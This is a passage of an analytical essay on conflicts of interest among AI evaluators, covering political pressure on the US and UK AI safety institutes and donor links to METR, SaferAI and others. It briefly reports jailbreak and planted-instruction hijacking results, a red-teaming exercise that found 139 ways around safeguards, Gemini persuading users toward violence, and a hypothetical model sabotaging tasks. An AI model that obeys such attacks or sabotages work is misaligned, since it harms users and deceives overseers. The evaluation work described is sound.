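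The centre's latest name makes the promotion more explicit. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications, on the grounds that the new term better reflects the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it did nearly all of its published work under the older name.

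An elected government is entitled to decide which risks its evaluators study, and changing their mandate does not skew the tests they still run. But if the new mandate leaves out bias, for example, a lack of findings about bias is not evidence that a model has none.

### Appointments and budgets

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer reported that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Some officials gave a similar explanation to The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

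Burns's old job could have been a conflict of interest when CAISI tested Anthropic's models, but he could have recused himself from those tests. The White House instead removed him, which gave every later director a reason to worry about appearing friendly to a company the president dislikes. Political pressure can therefore make an evaluator too harsh on companies that are out of favour and too lenient on those that are in favour.

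Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Burns's successor also left quickly, resigning in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that staff closer to the president might gain prominence and money. Both could happen, because an evaluator that reports to the White House is more likely to be heard but less free to report unwelcome findings.

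CAISI's budget gives politicians another way to influence it, and is too small for the work. Congress gave CAISI $10 million a year for three successive years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By comparison, Accenture expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its embedded evaluation work with Anthropic. CAISI cannot easily test every important model with so little money, so its leaders have to choose, and they may prefer work that pleases the people who set next year's budget.

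OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to get more money and responsibility. It may value competent testers it already knows. The Journal also reported that AI companies might have to change their release plans if national-security officials took over testing and judged their models too risky, so OpenAI may prefer CAISI to that likely alternative. Although OpenAI pays CAISI's staff nothing, they have to evaluate a company that lobbies for a bigger budget for them.

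Transformer reported that the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Transformer regards these links as a source of influence, and they probably help findings reach people who can act on them. But an adviser who helps the prime minister attract AI investment may have to judge a finding that would drive a company away.

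### Ministries as promoters and customers

UK AISI's parent department is responsible for bringing AI investment to Britain. In February 2025, on the day the institute changed its name, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that also covered possible investment in data centres. The institute tests products from both companies, which its ministers have publicly welcomed as partners.

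Transformer describes the same problem in Washington, where the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. A harsh evaluation of an American model could hurt sales that the department is trying to increase.

Governments also buy AI products. NIST announced an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations when the federal government buys AI for USAi, a platform that gives its agencies access to AI tools. A buyer has good reason to want strict tests before signing a contract, because it will have to deal with any faults afterwards. Once thousands of officials use the product, though, a bad result embarrasses whoever chose it. The government could reduce this conflict by having CAISI finish and publish its tests before the purchase and letting officials outside the purchasing team decide whether to retest later.

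AI companies help fund the Alignment Project, a programme led by UK AISI that gives grants to outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among its backers when it started in July 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a fund that then totalled about £27 million. This money pays for research grants, not for the institute's tests of the companies' models, so it is a much weaker tie than an evaluation fee. Still, an unfavourable test result could make a company less willing to contribute again. The institute could keep fundraising staff out of decisions about evaluations.

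Neither institute can make a company hand over a model, so their staff have some of METR's reasons to stay on good terms with companies, even though taxpayers cover their salaries. But a government does have other powers over companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among the president's advisers. This is a failure at the last of the six decisions, how to act on the findings, and even a perfectly independent test might have made no difference.

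### Secrecy and the halt of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. A week later the Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. White House officials had also instructed CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

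In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and that they had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with AI companies and researchers.

Agencies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A report that explains how to make a model write a working cyberattack could help criminals, and a published test is useless once companies train their models on it. But an agency can also use secrecy to hide a poor test or an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies, just as they can't with Anthropic's redactions. The NSA has a further conflict because it collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems.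 It may want to keep a hacking technique secret so that it can use it itself.

According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian government's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should clearly explain the purpose and method of a test while withholding dangerous details. Under this sensible compromise, CAISI could have published, for example, whether a model passed a hacking test without releasing the attack.

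The halt had exceptions. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July (NIST, 2026). Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In November, the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

An agency that publishes mainly on foreign models can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. If it tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds a serious weakness in three of each, and publishes only the Chinese results, readers will learn of three flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

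### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first large evaluation of a Chinese developer is the easiest to criticise. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

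Lutnick introduced these results by claiming that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI ran the evaluation in response to the president's AI Action Plan, which required it to study Chinese models. The announcement called these models "adversary AI", a label highlighted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). An informed outsider could reasonably doubt the impartiality of an evaluation that a minister presents as a national victory. But Lutnick's words cannot change a benchmark score, so the evaluation's methods matter more than how he presented it.

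CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, described its methods in more detail. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's overall ability from its results on many tasks. Its formula for the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the scores, and converted the abilities into a points scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

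DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solves half. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

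| Test | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | ARC Prize and a few others | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | The public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | The public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | The public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
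| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | The public | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek looks much weaker on the private tests than on most of the public ones. A suspicious reader might think that CAISI built PortBench to favour American models, but the difference could also have innocent causes. DeepSeek may have trained on material from the public tests, and leading models now score so high on the science and mathematics tests that their results cannot differ much.

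The innocent explanations seem more likely. ARC-AGI-2 comes from an outside foundation, CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and DeepSeek does badly on both. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to rule out errors in its own setup. But the eight-month estimate still depends on CAISI's decision to weight five subjects equally, and the gap would shrink if mathematics counted for more. An outside team with access to PortBench could check the part of the result that readers now have to take on trust.

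CAISI has also published results that don't support Lutnick's message. It found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although its 2025 evaluation had found that a comparable American model cost less on average. It had earlier reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.

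CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was even more balanced. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, and found that none of the publicly available attacks could hijack it. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator trying to make a Chinese model look bad could have left the prompt out.

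The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution because CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public receives them, including extra filters outside the model. The result is useful to a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself, but it is weaker evidence about Z.ai's own service, which may have additional protections. CAISI disclosed this limitation.

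CAISI also tests models for political bias in only one direction, measuring how often they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. This is legitimate to measure, but CAISI's published evaluations contain no equivalent test for the American government's positions, so a model's bias toward them would not lower its score.

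Rivalry with China seems to have influenced which models CAISI writes about and how politicians present the results more than it has influenced the measurements. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) involved staff from a second government, which provides a check on errors. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But the two governments are allies and may both want Chinese models to be behind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would be.

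### What UK AISI publishes about its government's partners

The UK institute is a better test of whether a public body will criticise companies its government wants to please. In August and September 2026 it published unfavourable findings on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had agreements with its parent department, had contributed to the Alignment Project, and could refuse to give the institute their next models.

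The institute also finds faults that companies then report themselves. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The cards don't show whether CAISI found fewer, perhaps because it has less money and fewer staff, or shared findings that the companies did not credit.

This record makes it hard to argue that the UK government simply suppresses bad news about its partners, but the evidence is limited. Nobody outside the institute knows what it chose not to publish. The institute also has an interest in alarming results, since a finding that models are becoming dangerous helps justify its budget. And because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, a harder test would be publishing an unfavourable finding about Google DeepMind, which is owned by the American company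 Alphabet but has its headquarters in London and is often presented by British politicians as a national success.

### Outside evaluators with public contracts or grants

An outside evaluator that takes public money has more protection than a government department, because a minister cannot dismiss its director. How much control the government gains depends partly on how it pays. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish between evaluations that a government develops itself, evaluations it develops with contractors, and evaluations that outsiders develop with grants. Under a contract, the government usually specifies what the evaluator must deliver. Grant recipients usually have more freedom to choose the questions, but the funder still picks the subject and decides whether to renew.

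METR receives support from UK AISI and has a contract with the European AI Office to advise it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, so METR is helping a regulator decide how to judge the same companies that give METR access.

This contract creates two conflicts that have little to do with money. METR might recommend methods that it already uses, which would make its own expertise more valuable. An AI company might also withhold information from METR for fear that the information will help the regulator, even if METR keeps it confidential. METR could reduce the first problem by asking other evaluators to review its advice, and the second by having different people advise the regulator and work with AI companies.

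The financial pressure is probably slight, because the contract is small and METR has many other donors. METR does not give the amount from either government, though, so readers cannot compare the two amounts. If METR and UK AISI reached different conclusions about a model, METR would also be in the awkward position of having to explain publicly why one of its funders was wrong.

Control over publication can matter more than funding. In October 2024 NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming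 Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

If that account is right, NIST withheld the report because a future government might dislike it, before anyone in that government had told it to. Humane Intelligence's independence was no use to readers who never saw the findings. An outside evaluator can protect itself by insisting on a contract that lets it publish after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, leaving out only specific dangerous details.

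### Separating promotion from oversight

When one public body both promotes an industry and checks its safety, the usual remedy is to split the two jobs. The best-known example of such a body is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1954 had to encourage the growth of nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1965 it decided not to publish an updated study of the damage a reactor accident could cause, although the results were worse than those of its 1957 study. It released the material only in 1973.

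Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. After the split, the people who judged reactor safety no longer worked for an organisation whose success depended on building more reactors.

For aviation, Congress chose a milder remedy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was legally required both to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics argued that the FAA had been too protective of a growing airline. Later that year Congress removed promotion from the agency's main objectives and made safety its highest priority. Congress did not split the FAA, and the agency still had a duty to encourage the development of aviation.

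The FAA still depended on the industry's knowledge after its mandate changed. It continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft, including Boeing's employees for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public AI evaluator that lacks its own experts, computing power and access to models could become similarly dependent on the companies it evaluates, even if the law clearly requires it to put safety first.

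The proposals for CAISI would separate the two jobs only partly, if at all. Transformer reported that one draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would take CAISI out of NIST and also have it license private auditors, but would leave it in the Commerce Department. Its director would therefore still answer to the secretary responsible for promoting American business.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy instead. The department has strong national-security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it succeeded the agency that inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research and development work. The move would take CAISI from one department with a promotional role to another. A standalone agency would be closer to the 1974 split.

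### Fixed terms and a duty to publish

Several bills in Congress would write CAISI into law, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* described in early 2026. The main argument is continuity. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a House bill, called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

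A law that merely gives CAISI a permanent existence would not have saved Burns's job or prevented the halt in publication. Each of those problems needs its own rule:

| What has happened or could happen | Rule that would address it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The White House removes a director after four days | A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or neglect | The president may ignore the protection or challenge it in court |
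| Officials halt publication | A duty to publish a summary of every evaluation by a deadline | Officials may classify too much |
| The budget falls after an unwelcome report | Funding for several years at a time | A later legislature can change it |
| A company withholds its model | A legal power to demand access | The company may provide as little help as the law allows |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows both the strength and the weakness of fixed terms. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party, so a new president normally cannot replace them all at once. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson well before his term ended, without giving a cause.

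The Office for Budget Responsibility, which prepares Britain's official economic forecasts, is a useful model for the duty to publish. The Treasury funds it and its forecasts are often inconvenient for ministers, but a 2011 law requires it to publish them, and a committee of MPs must agree before a minister can appoint or dismiss its chair. UK AISI could get the same protections without leaving its parent department. A similar law could require it to list each model it has tested and its main conclusions, and to show any secret evidence to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

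UK AISI's findings reach government quickly because its leaders work closely with the prime minister's office and the security agencies. An institute fully separate from ministers might publish more freely but have less influence on what the government does next. The duty to publish seems the best place to start, because it would barely reduce that influence and would make any political interference easier to see.

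### Independence at the cost of speed and skill

People who favour private evaluators often grant that public bodies are more independent but argue that they are slow and short of experts. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the claims were hard to check. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the public auditors worked better, so their findings show only what governments have chosen.

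They rate public bodies as highly independent because of public scrutiny, but as inflexible in their use of resources. The rating describes an idealised public body, and CAISI fell well short of it in 2026 because officials had stopped it from publishing reports that the public could otherwise have scrutinised.

Speed matters because companies often leave evaluators little time before a release. UK AISI has described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, in which experts attack the model at length, can take several weeks. If a company offers only four or five days, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, any evaluator can do little beyond the automated tests. A public body is not necessarily slower than a private evaluator, and it could be faster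 if it had a legal right to see a model early, since a private evaluator would have to negotiate access.

The shortage of skilled staff is a more serious problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that experts in model testing can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty", which would bring in current knowledge but also people who expect to work for AI companies afterwards. UK AISI has recruited a larger team and keeps finding vulnerabilities that companies missed, which suggests that money solves much of this problem.

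Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or to state secrets. Private auditors, under public oversight, would examine companies' governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. CAISI's regular budget, spread across 200 people, would come to $50,000 each, which would also have to cover computing.

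## When philanthropists fund the evaluator

Philanthropists can pay for expertise that a small public body cannot afford. In 2026 METR, which relies mainly on donations, advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* At that top salary, CAISI's regular budget would pay for about 20 researchers and nothing else. Donors also cannot order METR to stop publishing, as officials ordered CAISI to do. But donors have their own investments and beliefs, and an evaluator that needs their money again has reason to take both into account.

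### How donors influence reports they never see

Donors help decide which evaluators exist. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest single funder of AI safety work. In a May 2026 hiring post, it described looking for gaps in the field, recruiting founders and starting projects to fill them, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. This approach can get someone to study a neglected risk much sooner, but it leaves Coefficient's staff to decide what counts as a gap.

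A project that doesn't fit a large funder's plans may not survive. The founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety platform, wrote in a postmortem that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, which gave him reason to feel aggrieved. The refusal may be explained by AI companies having released features similar to his tools. Readers of evaluation reports rarely hear about such cases, because evaluators without funding don't publish reports.

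Donors also choose which risks evaluators study. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Manipulation therefore seems worth funding, but the donors chose it before the new tests began, and the $700,000 could have paid for tests of other risks.

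Donors also gain influence when grants come up for renewal. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents this as a sign that the field is fragile, and notes that Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25 million over the years. The drop may look worse than it was, because American charities usually record a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year they receive it, so one year's reported income can fund several years of work. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at that rate. But an organisation that relies on a few large grants has to persuade the same few people each time it needs more money.

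Staff may also adjust their work to what they think donors want. Suppose a model ruins a task in 3 of 100 runs, and an evaluator can't tell whether the model misunderstood the instructions or sabotaged the work. If her main donor fears that AI will deceive people, she may find it easier to justify spending another month investigating sabotage. She may also share that fear, because donors tend to fund people who agree with them about what is dangerous. In that case the donor has influenced the report by choosing her, even if she never thinks about the next grant.

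### Financial stakes and convictions

A donor who owns part of an AI company gains when that company does well, so an evaluator funded by that donor could be more lenient towards the company and harsher towards its rivals. A donor's belief that AI may cause a catastrophe could push the evaluator towards alarm, because reports of little danger weaken the case for the donor's past grants and may make the next one harder to justify.

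It is debatable whether a funder's belief that AI is dangerous is a conflict of interest. Few people would pay to test AI models for dangers they considered imaginary. People who fund cancer research think cancer is a serious problem, and that alone rarely makes anyone distrust the research. The belief becomes a conflict when evaluators' income depends on confirming it, as when a donor renews grants only to groups that keep finding new dangers.

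A donor can be convinced that AI is dangerous and also own shares in Anthropic. These interests don't cancel out, because they affect different questions. The conviction favours a finding that models pose a serious risk, while the shares favour a finding that Anthropic handles that risk better than its rivals. A report that reached both conclusions would suit such a donor particularly well, so readers should check its evidence more carefully than usual.

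SaferAI scores the safety practices of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently ranks first. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on projects that include the rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

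But SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may have the best practices in a weak field. SaferAI publishes its method, so someone with no ties to Anthropic could rescore the companies from the same documents and see whether the order changes. Until then, Anthropic's top ranking is more open to doubt than its low score, because the funder's shares in Anthropic give SaferAI no reason to mark the company down.

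There is some evidence that METR doesn't simply tell worried donors what they expect to hear. On its *Why donate?* page, METR advertises a controlled trial which found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. If METR thought its donors wanted only alarming results, it would probably have left that trial out, although the other two projects on the page are more worrying.

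METR's finding about Anthropic's research speed was alarming. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR would have reported a smaller number if it had set out to confirm its staff's forecasts. Donors' convictions could still influence which subjects METR studies, since an organisation with different donors might have spent those months on something other than runaway AI research.

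### METR's donors

METR got its first large grant in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND, of which about $17 million was for METR. METR was still asking for fairly modest sums a year later, when its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

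Business Standard reported that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Protos doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million, which is misleading because the commitments may cover several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months. Beth Barnes said METR's main problem was finding researchers, not money. METR had about 35 employees at the time. If each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, $71 million would last about four years at that size, so METR could risk disappointing a donor.

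METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which give to many causes besides AI, as well as Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, and from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. The list gives no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether the largest donor provides 5% of METR's income or half. It also doesn't name the people who gave to the pooled funds.

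METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, including gifts made at an employee's direction. It says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its rule was once looser. In an earlier appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was open to gifts from AI company employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have received 49% of its income from people whose savings were largely in the companies it assessed.

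The present ban removes that possibility, but it also rules out donations from AI company employees, who include many of the wealthiest people who care about METR's work. In the same appeal, METR explained that it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and that its fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree. The ban does not cover investors and former employees, who may own just as many shares.

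### AVERI and gifts from AI company employees

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, accepts money that METR refuses. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it to promote independent safety audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards its goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, the investor Geoff Ralston and employees of leading AI companies.

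Brundage presents the employees' gifts as a sign that people who "know where the bodies are buried" support audits. This is plausible, since an employee who wanted to protect her employer from scrutiny would have little reason to pay for a campaign for more of it. AVERI also has fewer opportunities than METR to go easy on a particular model, because it mainly designs and promotes audits.

Donations from AI company employees could influence the kind of audit AVERI recommends. Employees might sincerely favour standards that their own company already meets and its rivals don't. For example, a company with strong information security and a weak system for staff complaints would look better under a standard that gave more weight to security. How much this matters depends on what share of the $7.5 million came from employees, and whether most of them work for the same company. The AI Underwriting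 Company also has a commercial interest, since Brundage expects insurers to demand audits before they cover AI risks.

### The alleged chain from Anthropic's shares to METR

In a widely read post on X about METR, Kevin Bass (2026) concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He argued that METR depended on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that if Anthropic collapsed, many of METR's funders would too.

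The $7 billion figure starts from reporting by Forbes, which Protos summarised. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated that it was worth $500 million, and later put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, this gives

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

The two estimates are consistent, because 0.8% of Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion was about $490 million. But 0.8% is an upper limit, and Bass treated the result as the actual value.

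Bass also claimed that the stock made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. The table assumes that it has $10.1 billion in other assets and a full 0.8% of Anthropic. The last two rows use valuations that investors were discussing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*.

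| Anthropic's valuation | Value of a 0.8% stake | Share of the foundation's assets |
|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion (March 2025) | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | $7.7 billion | 43% |
| $1.5 trillion (possible listing) | $12 billion | 54% |
| $2 trillion (possible listing) | $16 billion | 61% |

On these assumptions, Bass was wrong about a majority when he wrote, but he could be right after the listing. New shares would reduce the foundation's percentage stake, so the figures in the last two rows are probably too high.

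The size of the stake matters for METR only if the money reaches it, and this is the weakest part of the accusation:

| Link in the chain | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Documented | Moskovitz confirmed it |
| Good Ventures is the entity that holds them | Inferred | Its tax filing groups private investments together and does not name Anthropic |
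| The stake is worth $7.7 billion | Inferred | An upper limit multiplied by a valuation |
| Good Ventures is the main funder behind Coefficient Giving's grants | Documented | The two are legally separate but long-standing partners |
| Coefficient or Good Ventures funds METR | Disputed | About $1.5 million went to METR's parent organisation in 2022; METR names neither among its current donors |
| Their money reaches METR through other funds | Inferred | METR does not name the donors behind the combined funds |
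| METR is lenient to Anthropic as a result | Disputed | Bass named no finding that the money had changed |

Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". This answers the charge of personal enrichment, but he still has an interest in the share price, because a more valuable foundation can do more for the causes he chose. Barnes likewise had a reason to care about the OpenAI shares she had pledged to charity. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, correctly pointed out that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient, but Coefficient recommends grants that Good Ventures pays for, so his objection is mostly about legal form. METR says in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

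Even a direct grant would not create much pressure of the kind Bass described. Suppose, with invented figures, that the foundation gave an evaluator $10 million a year and cut all its grants in proportion to any fall in its assets. A harsh report that lowered Anthropic's value by 2% would cost the foundation $154 million, or about 0.9% of its assets, and the evaluator would lose about $87,000 a year. If the shares became worthless, the evaluator would lose 43% of the grant, but hardly any single report could cause that. An annoyed donor would be a greater threat to the evaluator, because it could cancel all $10 million.

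Bass also argued that Anthropic's growth pays for ever louder warnings about AI, which advertise its models. On this theory, a mild METR report can be read as leniency towards Anthropic and a frightening one as advertising, so no METR finding could count against it. A fair test would have to specify in advance which findings the funding should produce, such as milder conclusions about Anthropic than about OpenAI on the same evidence.

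### Better-documented links

Tallinn's link to METR is better documented than Moskovitz's. He led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021, and METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. Anthropic's announcement of the round also named Eric Schmidt as an investor, and Schmidt Sciences is his and his wife's philanthropic organisation. Jane Street, some of whose staff give to METR, bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX in 2024. METR's list doesn't show how much each donor gave or which still own Anthropic shares. Bass was therefore right to suspect that people with a stake in Anthropic help to fund METR, although he based his argument on the wrong donor.

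His chain also fits Epoch AI better than METR. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, totalling about $47.8 million. The latest was for $22.7 million. By comparison, the page lists $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025. Epoch runs benchmarks that compare Anthropic's models with those of its rivals, so a critic could reasonably ask whether its largest donor's shares affect its choice of tests. A benchmark score leaves less room for favouritism than a judgement about risk does, and outsiders can often rerun the test.

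Redwood Research is another case, because a funder with a stake in Anthropic could also gain from harsh findings about OpenAI. Redwood received its Open Philanthropy grants before it joined METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Nothing suggests that this money influenced the investigation. The evidence came from OpenAI's own records, and the investigators softened parts of their report after OpenAI commented, which a shareholder in a rival would not want.

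### How concentrated the money is

The 2026 study of system cards found that the same few funders recur behind AI evaluators, but it did not measure how much each one gives. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30–40% of all the funding the article could track. This estimate is rough at best. The article later gives the same figure for Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011, so the two statements can't both be right.

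Coefficient itself published a post called "AI safety and security need more funders". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, which left the field more dependent on the remaining donors. The next largest funders include Longview, with $198 million for reducing AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $150 million since 2019. These figures may count some money twice, because Longview passes on other people's donations.

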